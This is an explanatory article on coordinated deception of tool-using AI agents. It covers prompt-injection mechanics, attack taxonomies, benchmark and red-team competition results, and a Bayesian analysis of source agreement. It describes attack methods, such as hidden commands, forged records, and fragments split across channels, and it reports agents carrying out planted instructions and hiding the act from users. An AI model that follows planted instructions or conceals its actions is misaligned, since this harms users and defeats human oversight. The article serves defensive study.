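# Coordinated deception of tool-using AI agents through several input channels

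## What is coordinated deception of an AI agent?

Coordinated deception of an AI agent is the use of two or more planted sources to support the same false claim or harmful instruction. An agent here is a language model that works through a user's task in steps, calling tools (such as a web search, a mailbox or a file store) and reading what they return. A planted source is a page, message, document or record that an attacker wrote or altered for an agent to read. A channel is any route by which outside content reaches the agent. The attacker relies on the agent to find the same thing in several places and treat the agreement as corroboration, which is the support a claim gains when sources that could have disagreed all back it.

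Suppose an AI agent is processing a company's invoices. An email gives new bank details for one supplier, and a web page and a PDF in a shared folder give the same details. The supplier may have changed banks, or one person may have written all three, and the texts could be the same in either case.

Parts of the problem are older than language models. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) traces it partly to the Sybil attack, in which one controller appears under many identities, and the informational cascade, in which successive decisions converge without adding independent evidence. Agents make deception more dangerous because they act on what they read. A plain chatbot takes one input and returns one output, whereas *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) notes that an agent keeps memory across sessions and operates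 browsers, file systems and payment services.

### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that drives OpenAI's programming agent, Codex CLI, and other agents. The software around the model, called the harness, first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the user's request. Most items in the prompt have a role that indicates how much weight the model should give them. In Codex, the system role carries the most weight, followed by developer, user and assistant.

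The harness sends this prompt to the model, which generates either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as opening a file. If the model requests a tool call, the harness carries it out and appends the output to the prompt. It then sends the whole prompt back to the model, which generates the next step. The cycle ends when the model generates a message for the user instead of another tool call. A single turn can contain hundreds of calls.

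Codex begins each new prompt with an exact copy of the previous one, so whatever a tool returned at the second step is still in the input at the fortieth, unless the conversation has grown too long and the harness has replaced it with a shorter version. For the accounts assistant, the user's request, the company's payment rules, the email, the web page and the PDF are therefore all in one sequence of text. The model generates the next action, whether a payment or a question to the user, from that whole sequence.

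### Why the model does not keep data and instructions apart

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a command into a field meant for data and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database never interprets the field's contents as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against expecting the same fix for language models. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, with no separate mechanisms for commands and data. David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

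Developers label the parts of a prompt with markers that show where the user's words end and a tool's output begins. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well models represent these labels internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only from the labels' effect on the activations. They then applied it to text whose style conflicted with its label. When passages sounded like a user but carried the tool label, the classifier assigned 87.6% to "user" and 9.3% to "tool" in one of the models. Its output mostly followed the style, which an attacker controls, rather than the developer's label. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate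 rose from 2% where the measured confusion between roles was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

A different architecture might help models distinguish commands from data. In a standard model, a token has the same numerical representation, or embedding, whether it appears in a command or in a document, and the model has to infer the difference from context. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embedding of every data token by a quarter turn, so that each pair of coordinates (a, b) becomes (−b, a). This marks the token as data from the first layer. After ordinary fine-tuning, models of 7 to 13 billion parameters with this change scored between 12.3 and 44.1 percentage points higher on a test of whether a model carries out stray instructions only where it should. The average success rate of planted instructions fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6%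 to 28.1% on another.

That is a real improvement, but it seems unlikely to help the accounts assistant much. The assistant's job is to use the data it finds, and a false account number can be correctly labeled "data".

### Four things an attacker can plant

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, and early work assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first account of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read while working for someone else. They demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat and against code-completion engines. The planted text could sit on a web page or in a code repository until a search fetched it, or arrive by email. They also noticed that, after reading a single planted item, the model might run further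 searches for evidence to support it and might be selective about which sources it displayed.

The best-studied attacks plant instructions, meaning text in a document that reads as a command to the agent, and much defensive work tries to detect them. But an attacker can also plant a false claim that contains no command. *Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) classifies attacks on language models as direct or indirect, and by whether they use instructions or data, and argues that researchers had neglected indirect attacks that use data. In one example, a site sells airline tickets and promises to refund most of the price. A ticket-buying agent does well to take the offer if the promise is honest, so the text is an attack only if the promise is a lie. A filter that looks for commands would miss it, and true and false claims generally look the same. Schlichtkrull tested 19 models of that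 period on 60 invented cases, each with one misleading document, and without protection they passed the content on to the user between 61.7% and 98.3% of the time.

A forged record is a false claim made to look like something the agent's own system keeps, such as a knowledge base entry, a log, or a note of a past approval. It is convincing because of where it is stored. Many agents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means they answer questions using passages that the system fetches from a document collection. *AI Agent Traps*, a 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, describes how an agent that retrieves fabricated records from such a collection treats them as verified fact.

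The last possibility is a set of items that support one another. Only this is coordinated deception, though the set may include any of the other kinds of item. In the supplier case, the email might contain an instruction to update the account, the web page might make a bare claim, and the PDF might be a forged record. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists, separately from falsified documents and prompt injection, the danger that coordinated agents can make one claim appear to have several independent sources, especially when an adversary can create many identities or channels.

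In a coordinated attack, an agent that doubts an email and looks for a second source can find one that the attacker also wrote. Schlichtkrull advises agents to corroborate a claim with outside evidence and to evaluate the trustworthiness of the sources. A coordinated attack makes corroboration unsafe without that evaluation. Experiments are needed to show how much agreement between sources strengthens the deception in practice. Boots, working with one small model, found no clear effect from adding publishers.

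A borderline case arises when an attacker plants one report and lets honest publishers copy it. The agent then sees just what it would see in a coordinated attack, although only one source was planted. Boots states that copying alone does not make those publishers attackers or amount to a Sybil attack. This distinction matters to anyone investigating the incident afterwards, but it gives the agent very little help at the time.

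### What the accounts assistant would need to know

The assistant would need to know where each of the three notices of new bank details came from before it could count them as agreement. Boots counts evidence by its root, the original observation or author from which one or more reports descend. Three publishers who draw on one assertion therefore supply one evidence root. If the PDF reached the folder as an attachment to the email, and whoever sent the email also runs the web page, the assistant has read one assertion three times. It would also need to know whether any of the three could have given different details, which a web page created only to carry the notice could not have done.

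Boots also separates identity, evidence and authorisation, which are easy to confuse in the supplier case. An email from the supplier's real mailbox may still be false, because an intruder could have sent it. Even if the new details are correct, the assistant may not have permission to make the change if the company requires a finance manager to sign off. Boots gives the example of an agent preparing an event brief. A peer service reports that the necessary resources are available and that the brief has been approved for release, and other services summarise this report. The agent needs evidence that the resources are available and actual permission to release the brief. Repeated summaries of the report do not grant that permission.

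None of this information is in the three texts. The assistant would have to check sources their author could not have written, such as contact details the company had before the email arrived, and then the company's own record of who may approve a change.

### What the attacker can reach

A threat model is a description of what an attacker can and cannot do. In the usual threat model for this problem, the attacker can write to some of the places that an agent reads: public web pages, social media posts, code repositories and the user's inbox. The attacker cannot change the system prompt, the user's request, the model's weights or the harness code. Greshake and colleagues stress that the attacker has no direct interface to the system and needs almost no knowledge of the model behind it. Franklin and colleagues add shared company stores such as wikis, where someone may upload a file that the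 agent then indexes automatically. This requires a stronger assumption about the attacker's access than a public web page does, since most outsiders cannot upload anything to a company's wiki. An attack through several channels is only as plausible as the attacker's access to all of them.

Studies of retrieval measure this reach as the number of passages, k′, that the attacker has written among the k passages a system fetches for a question. Schlichtkrull describes a defence by Xiang and colleagues (2024) that keeps the information in the remaining k − k′ passages from being drowned out, provided that k′ is smaller than k. Schlichtkrull notes that the model may still base its answer on the planted passages. If the attacker has written all k passages, comparing them cannot help.

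An attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) calls these the source and the sink. (A source in this sense is an opening for the attacker, whereas a planted source is a particular text.) In the supplier case, the three notices are the source and the payment tool is the sink. David C advises organisations to assume the worst case, that a successful injection amounts to giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. OpenAI also reports that the most effective real attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by pretence, more than crude commands. Detecting such an attack by filtering incoming text becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context that would expose it.

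### The six classes in *AI Agent Traps*

Franklin and colleagues offer the broadest classification so far of content that attackers write for agents to find. They sort these traps by the part of the agent or its surroundings that each one targets.

| Class | Target | How it works | Does it use several sources? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content Injection | Perception | Hides commands in parts of a page or file that software parses and people do not see | Not necessarily |
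| Semantic Manipulation | Reasoning | Tilts the agent's conclusions through wording, framing and context, without an overt command | Sometimes |
| Cognitive State | Memory and learning | Corrupts document collections, stored memories or the examples an agent learns from | Often, when fabricated records enter a collection |
| Behavioural Control | Action | Commands the agent to leak data, drop its safeguards or start sub-agents | Not necessarily |
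| Systemic | Many agents together | Exploits the way agents react to shared signals and to one another | Yes, in two of its five forms |
| Human-in-the-Loop | The human overseer | Uses the agent's output to exploit a reviewer's fatigue or trust in automation | Not necessarily |

The Semantic Manipulation class concerns reasoning. It covers slanted or authoritative-sounding prose and text that presents a harmful request as an exercise so that a checking model lets it through. It also covers what the paper calls persona hyperstition, in which a description of a model circulates on the web, returns to the model through search or training, and shapes its output until it matches the description.

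Two other classes also include attacks that spread content over several sources. Under Cognitive State, an attacker adds fabricated statements to a document collection, and a handful of documents can be enough to change the answers to chosen questions. Systemic includes Sybil attacks, in which one actor runs many false agent identities to sway a collective decision. It also includes Compositional Fragment Traps, in which an attacker divides harmful content among web pages, emails and documents so that each piece looks harmless and the whole appears only when a group of agents combines them. The fragments don't support a shared claim, so requiring a second source for every claim would do little to protect an agent against them. Sybil attacks are closest to the supplier case, but they use false agents instead of false documents. The scheme classifies attacks by target, so coordinated deception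 has no class of its own, and Franklin and colleagues say that some traps overlap.

Franklin has described the evidence more confidently than the paper does. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps* quotes Franklin's post on X saying that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks. The paper calls the Systemic and Human-in-the-Loop classes more theoretical than the rest, and Compositional Fragment Traps "currently more hypothetical". For Compositional Fragment Traps, it cites work on backdoors, which are hidden triggers in a model that fire only when all of several scattered keys appear. That work is suggestive, but it did not test agents reading planted pages. Sybil attacks have more direct support. Cui and Du (2025) found that simulated agents under common control could pass as independent voices and push a group of other agents towards a wrong consensus.

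## How often do planted instructions work on current agents?

Planted instructions now succeed in at most a few percent of attempts against the most resistant models, but far more often against less resistant ones. An attacker who can keep trying has a higher chance of success than the rate for a single attempt. The best-documented tests plant only one text at a time, so they provide a baseline for coordinated deception but don't measure it.

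### From fixed test sets to live attackers

Two benchmarks from 2024, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, set the pattern for later tests. Each gives an agent an ordinary task, places an attacker's instruction in a tool's output, and records the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 was vulnerable between 24% and 47% of the time in InjecAgent. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, reported that its own attacks on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the AgentDojo environment succeeded 57% of the time on average over five injection tasks.

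These figures are now out of date. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives results for 11 recent models on AgentDojo's tasks, which the company ran in its own harness. Each model faced 949 attacked episodes, each containing one fixed message that posed as the user. With no defensive prompt, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Kimi K3 never carried out the attacker's goal, GLM-5.3 did so in 0.1% of episodes, and Reflection's own model, Beam, did so in 3.1%. But the rate was 32.5% for GPT-OSS-120B and 43.4% for Inkling 1T.

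An agent can also have a low rate because it does very little. AgentDojo therefore scores the user's task separately from the attacker's. Nemotron 3 Ultra followed the planted message in 1.2% of episodes, but it completed only 60.8% of the user tasks without an attack, and Reflection attributes part of its low rate to not acting at all.

Even zero successes in 949 episodes is statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.3%, and this test uses only one well-known message. Reflection says the test does not measure resistance to attackers who adapt their text to the model. The rate can also depend on the tasks. With the same message, Muse Glimmer's rate was 3.0% on the AgentDojo tasks and 17.0% on those of a newer benchmark, AgentDyn.

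### The public competition

People who adapt their attacks are a harder test for agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) describes a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, which the AI security company Gray Swan held in late 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 frontier models and succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3.2% of attempts.

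The organisers wrote 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent uses tools for work such as shopping, healthcare or finance; in 15, it works on code; and in eight, it operates a graphical interface through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. Every scenario begins partway through a conversation, after the user has made an ordinary request and the agent has started on it. The participant fills one marked place in the outside content. The agent then gets a single turn, in which it can make several tool calls.

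The harmful act is always related to the agent's task, which makes it harder to spot. In one scenario, a user wants to know about urgent emails. The attacker's text, placed in a marketing message, tries to make the agent mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

An attack normally had to pass two tests to count as successful. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful act. A second judge scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three points, always including whether the answer concealed the injection and the act, and each score had to exceed 7. The final answer was judged because users tend to read only that, and few will go through a long log of tool calls even if one exists. Both tests were used in 32 scenarios, while seven checked only the act and two checked only the answer.

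Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate of the 13 models, 0.5%, and participants found at least one working attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards its result. (The rates by model exclude a trial round of four scenarios.) The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 8.5%, and participants found a working attack in all 37 scenarios. Scores on a test of graduate-level science did not reliably predict resistance to attacks, and Dziemian and colleagues think how a developer trains its models matters more than the models' capability.

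The headline rates count a harmful act only if the agent also concealed it, so they understate how often agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful act in about 16% of attempts and hid it well enough in about 53% of those cases, which gives its headline rate of 8.5%. Opus 4.5 passed the concealment test in about 24% of the cases where it acted, so it must have acted at roughly four times its headline rate of 0.5%. An attacker who wants one quick payment and does not mind discovery afterwards would care about how often agents act, whether or not they hide it.

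Other features of the design, however, tend to raise the measured success rates. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, while most real attackers would have to guess at both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single turn. They also switched off extended reasoning in all but three of the models, and in a later comparison Kimi K2 was somewhat more resistant with reasoning on.

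The success rate also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants could try a text, look at the agent's response and request a verdict only if it seemed promising. They requested 67,634 verdicts, and every other attempt counted as a failure. Counting only the attempts submitted for a verdict would raise the overall success rate from 3.2% to 12.8%. Both figures are valid, but the lower one includes many exploratory attempts that a skilled attacker could make in private, on a copy of the same model, before sending anything to a victim.

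In a follow-up experiment, Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model and ran them against every model. Opus 4.5 failed 2.5% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 45%. The few attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on every other model, at rates from 44% to 81%, whereas none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who can beat the strongest model may therefore be able to beat the others with little extra effort.

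### Newer models

Gray Swan repeated the competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to Reflection AI. The later scenarios focus on harm that is hard to undo, such as leaked private data, destroyed files and unintended payments. The organisers planned new scenarios and current models for each round, so a drop in the attack success rate between rounds could reflect better models or harder scenarios.

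Developers also publish results in system cards, which accompany new models and describe their testing. VentureBeat reported the figures in Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covered the company's card for Claude Opus 5. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reported OpenAI's result for GPT-6 Sol. The follow-up to the public competition included one later Google model, Gemini 3 Pro.

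| Model | Test | Attacker's success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Constrained coding environment, no added safeguards | 0% over 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface with extended thinking, no added safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 5.5% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
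| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general injection test | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection evaluation | 2.87% | Cross |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Successful attacks collected in the competition | 16% | Dziemian and colleagues |

Newer models in each family do better. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 16%, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same attacks, and Opus 5's rate on Gray Swan's test was less than half its predecessor's. The browser result is the most striking. VentureBeat's article on the Opus 4.8 card reported a hijacking rate of 31% for Anthropic's browser agent before safeguards engaged, though that figure and the later zero may not cover the same set-up. The test that produced the zero also had only 129 scenarios. If those were a random sample of the situations a browser agent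 meets, up to about 2.3% of such situations could still be breakable. Opus 5 is also no longer Anthropic's newest model, since Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Mowshowitz (2026) reviews their system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

The table can't be used to rank companies. Opus 4.6 alone ranges from 0% to 17.8% depending on where it works, and developers use different tests. According to VentureBeat's comparison, Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 relied on Gray Swan's tests and an internal browser evaluation, whereas OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 relied on an internal evaluation of connectors, which link a model to outside services.

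A model's general reputation for safety is a poor guide to how well it resists planted instructions. Li and colleagues ranked 12 models on four safety benchmarks and found that the rankings' agreement was only 0.10, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks covered direct misuse and misaligned goals as well as injection, and a model that refuses to help a criminal can still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

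For Google's newest models, the available evidence comes from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security. It describes its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, as the only known one with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model is vulnerable even though other known benchmarks have not shown it. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding failures, but its tests use long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, that are closer to what companies want agents to do.

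### What a small rate means over many attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability r. It fails with probability 1 − r, and if attempts are independent, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

With r = 0.5%, the rate for Opus 4.5 in the competition, an attacker has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, about 39% in 100, and about 63% in 200. Here n counts only attacks aimed at the agent, not the honest web pages it reads.

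Some published results give the success rate for both one attempt and many, so we can check the formula against them. For Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates from a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. The figures for Opus 4.6 are for the graphical interface without safeguards.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
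|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

The formula is fairly accurate at ten attempts and inaccurate at 100 or more, probably mainly because scenarios differ in difficulty. If half of all scenarios have a 1% success rate per attempt and the other half are unbreakable, the average is 0.5%, but 200 attempts on a randomly chosen scenario have only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once. The competition shows the same pattern. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or about 320 per scenario if spread evenly. At a uniform 0.5% success rate, about seven of the 37 scenarios should have survived, but 24 did.

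Attackers also learn, so the formula can underestimate the defender's risk. Participants reused texts that had worked, and Dziemian and colleagues think this explains why successes against several models began to rise faster partway through. When they ran successful attacks on Claude and GPT models a second time, at least half worked again. An attacker who has found an effective text therefore has a much higher than 0.5% chance of succeeding on the next attempt.

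Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large number of successful attacks can be one attack repeated many times. In the competition, a single participant submitted 63 nearly identical texts that together worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This also matters for a company that runs many copies of one agent. If 200 copies read the same planted page, a text that works on the model may deceive a large share of them at once, so the risks to each copy are not independent.

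Outside a test, a company that notices one strange email can block the sender and end the attempts long before the two-hundredth. The concealment criterion matters here because an agent that hides what it did removes the most likely warning.

Reflection reports that Gray Swan tested Beam with Shade, an automated attacker that makes up to 200 attempts per scenario, and recorded both the share of attempts that worked and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked. The indirect injection test used 85 recorded agent sessions. In this and several other areas of harm, individual attempts rarely worked, but repeated attempts could still succeed in most scenarios. The share of scenarios is usually the more useful measure for someone deciding whether to connect an agent to a payment tool.

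### One planted text at a time

In each competition scenario, the attacker had one injection point, a fixed part of a single outside source. Reflection planted one message in each attacked episode, and Gray Swan's Shade test replayed each session from one injection location. None of the three tests placed consistent content in more than one channel. The rates for Opus 5 and GPT-6 Sol measure overall resistance to injection and do not compare one planted item with several that agree.

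The figures therefore cannot show whether an agent that ignores an instruction in an email would follow it after also finding it on a web page. They also don't cover an agent whose second source is planted too, because in a test with one injection point the attacker controls nothing else the agent consults. The published rates could therefore be too low as a guide to coordinated attacks. They could also be too high, because a command that appears in two unrelated places may look stranger than one that appears once, and a filter has two chances to catch it. The tests also cover only planted instructions, and an attacker can plant the supplier's false bank details without including any.

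To measure the effect of agreement between planted items, an experimenter has to separate it from the effect of having more chances. If two items each succeeded 0.5% of the time, independently of each other, at least one would succeed about 1.0% of the time even if the agent never compared them. Only a rate clearly above that would suggest that the agreement had persuaded the agent. A fair experiment would compare agreeing items with the same number of items that do not support one another.

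Such an experiment needs many more attempts on a resistant model. An 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 0.5% and 1.0%, at the usual 5% significance level, requires about 4,700 independent attempts in each group. If one item succeeds 5% of the time, two independent items would succeed 9.75% of the time, and about 470 attempts per group would be enough to detect that difference.

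## When does agreement between sources count as evidence?

Agreement between sources counts as evidence for a claim when the sources would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. What each source reports must therefore depend at least partly on whether the claim is true, and the sources must be able to go wrong separately. If one attacker may have written all of them, confidence in the claim should rise with the first few sources that agree and then fall as more agree.

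### Copies and independent sources

Suppose that, before reading the email, the web page and the PDF, the accounts assistant puts the odds that the supplier has changed banks at 1 to 1. Suppose also each source is right 70% of the time, so it reports a change with probability 0.7 if there was one and 0.3 if there wasn't. Under Bayes' rule, the assistant multiplies its odds by the ratio of those probabilities, 7/3, for each independent source that reports a change.

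One source makes the odds 7 to 3, a confidence of 0.70. Two independent sources make them 49 to 9, or 0.845, and three make them 343 to 27, or 0.927. But if the web page and the PDF are copies of the email, they were certain to agree with it whether it was right or wrong. The likelihood ratio for each copy is 1, so confidence stays at 0.70 however many copies the assistant finds.

Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, counts reports as independent if each is directly influenced only by the fact it describes. Independent reports from good sources will still usually agree, because they describe the same fact. But once we know whether the supplier changed banks, one independent report doesn't help us predict another. Olsson builds on the philosopher C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 dismissed as absurd the idea that unreliable reporters would serve the truth if they "got together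 and fudged their stories into agreement". If one report slightly influences another, their agreement is weaker evidence, but it still counts.

Agreement between independent sources is evidence only if at least some of them do better than chance. If a source does no better than a coin toss, the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.5, and a hundred such sources leave the odds where they started. Laurence BonJour disputed this, holding that agreement between independent witnesses could create credibility even if no single witness had any. Olsson argues against BonJour by generalising a proof by Michael Huemer. Poston (2021), in *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence*, lists further proofs of this kind and asks how they bear on other conceptions of coherence. For the assistant, ten web pages with no known connection to the supplier are therefore weak support, even if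 ten different strangers wrote them.

### When one author may have written everything

The assistant doesn't know whether its sources are independent. Suppose it allows a 10% chance that one author planted the whole set and would assert the change of bank whether or not it happened. In the other 90% of cases, the sources are independent and right 70% of the time. The probability that n sources all report a change is then

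0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7ⁿ if there was a change, and

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3ⁿ if there wasn't.

With even prior odds, the justified confidence is the first number divided by the sum of the two. For three sources, the numbers are 0.4087 and 0.1243, so the confidence is 0.4087/0.5330, or about 0.77.

| Sources, all agreeing | Confidence if independent | Confidence if copies | Confidence with a 10% chance of planting | Chance that one author planted them all |
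|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 18% |
| 2 | 0.845 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.927 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 38% |
| 5 | 0.986 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 57% |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 89% |

Confidence rises at first because honest sources rarely all make the same mistake. Three would do so 2.7% of the time. But honest sources of this quality also rarely all get the answer right. Ten would do so less than 3% of the time, whereas a planted set always agrees. By the tenth source, planting is by far the most likely explanation for the agreement. Because a planted set carries no information about the supplier's bank, confidence falls back towards its starting point of 50%.

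Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed this effect using a hypothetical Roman pot. A laboratory test for whether the pot came from Britain or Italy has a 30% error rate. But in 1% of pots, the maker has added the substance that the test detects, so the result is positive 90% of the time wherever the pot came from. Confidence in a British origin peaks at about 0.95 after five positive results, then declines towards 0.5 as more positive results come in.

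They then applied the model to police identity parades, using error rates from an eyewitness experiment. If 1% of parades are so badly run that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time regardless of guilt, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt from 50% to 95%. Even if only one parade in 10,000 has this fault, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

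Gunn and colleagues also consider a hidden fault that is more common on one side. If 80% of the contaminated pots were British, confidence would settle at 0.8 instead of 0.5. This matters for the supplier because planted bank details are usually false. If nine in ten planted sets are false, and the overall chance of planting is still 10%, ten agreeing sources justify a confidence of only about 0.20, which is lower than the assistant's confidence before it read anything.

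The fall depends on the questionable assumption that an attacker is as likely to plant ten sources as three. If the chance that someone planted all ten were only 0.1%, their agreement would justify a confidence of about 0.97. The assumption seems reasonable for web pages, which are easy to produce, but much less so for sources in places that few people can write to.

An agreeing source that the attacker can't reach is stronger evidence than another that the attacker might have written. In the table, confidence is 0.77 after three agreeing sources, and a fourth agreeing source of the same kind lowers it to 0.75. A fourth that the attacker couldn't have touched, such as a call to a phone number the company already had, would instead raise it to about 0.88, even if that source is also right only 70% of the time.

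Disagreement can also be reassuring. Gunn and colleagues discuss a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, under which a defendant went free if all the judges voted to convict. A court of 23 judges heard ordinary capital cases, and in the identity-parade model, 23 unanimous witnesses would leave guilt scarcely more likely than not. In the supplier model, nine sources for the change and one against would justify a confidence of 0.999, compared with 0.56 for ten out of ten. The difference arises only because the model assumes that a planted set never contains a dissenter, so an agent shouldn't make it a rule to trust a split result over a unanimous one.

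### Agreement on an unlikely detail

The calculations so far treat the question as yes or no, but an account number has many possible wrong values. Suppose two independent sources each give the right number 70% of the time and otherwise pick one of a million wrong numbers at random. They will agree on the right number 49% of the time and on the same wrong number about once in 11 million times. If they agree, it is extremely unlikely to be because of separate mistakes.

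In *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), Bovens and Hartmann separately assess the independence of sources, their reliability, and the plausibility and coherence of what they report. The book's chapter *Testimony* examines "too odd not to be true" reasoning, in which several independent witnesses to an unlikely story may deserve more confidence than witnesses to a likelier one. This can happen partly because independent witnesses are less likely to arrive at an odder detail by accident. With millions of possible account numbers, for example, they are unlikely to name the same one by chance.

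How strongly agreement between sources supports a claim depends on whether the sources are independent. A long account number that appears in three places is strong evidence that the three texts have a common origin, but that origin could be the supplier or an attacker. The match makes an honest mistake very unlikely, but it is not evidence against a coordinated lie.

Shared mistakes can sometimes reveal copying. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) describes earlier methods that look for false values shared between web sources and give copied evidence less weight. These methods suit large collections, where sources make many claims and some of the errors are identifiable. But the assistant has only three texts about one supplier, and it doesn't yet know whether they are false.

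### Juries that share their evidence

Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem shows that if every juror is right more than half the time and the jurors err independently, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that jurors normally see the same evidence, which may mislead all of them. For example, the wind might have blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime.

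In this model, the truth influences the evidence, which influences the votes. The votes are independent given the evidence, but not given only the truth. Suppose we know that a defendant is guilty and that the first ten jurors voted to acquit. We would conclude that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too.

When jurors share the same evidence, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence points the right way as the jury grows. Additional jurors help correct misreadings of the evidence, but don't help when the evidence itself is misleading. If guilt starts at even odds and the evidence misleads 10% of the time, whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, a unanimous verdict can never justify more than 90% confidence. A court that required 95% couldn't convict anyone, even with ten million jurors. Earlier models in which jurors followed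 opinion leaders mostly showed that dependence slowed the approach to certainty, provided it wasn't too strong, whereas shared evidence lowers the maximum accuracy a jury can approach.

Gunn and colleagues find a similar limit in cryptography. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so k repetitions should reduce the error to 4⁻ᵏ. But a memory fault could make the program accept every number, so that all the repetitions fail together, and adding more wouldn't reduce that risk. Gunn and colleagues estimate the chance of such a fault at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the error rate that designers aim for.

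In the jury model, confidence rises to a ceiling and stays there as more jurors agree. Dietrich and List assume we already know that the jurors share their evidence, so a unanimous vote doesn't change what we believe about how the votes are connected. In the supplier model, confidence falls because the assistant doesn't know how its sources are connected, and each new agreement makes it more likely that a single author wrote them all.

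### A report that adds nothing

AI agents can produce new versions of old evidence very cheaply. One agent summarises a page, another translates the summary, and a third receives both as separate reports. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a definition of when such a report adds nothing. Let Θ be the unknown fact, R the reports an agent already has, and Z a new report. Z is an "epistemic Sybil extension" if

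I(Θ; Z | R) = 0.

The left-hand side is conditional mutual information, the average amount that Z reduces uncertainty about Θ for someone who already knows R. A report can meet this definition without being false or looking like a copy. For example, an honest translation of something the agent has already read usually meets it. The same translation could be valuable to an agent that hadn't seen the original, so whether a report meets the definition always depends on what the agent already has.

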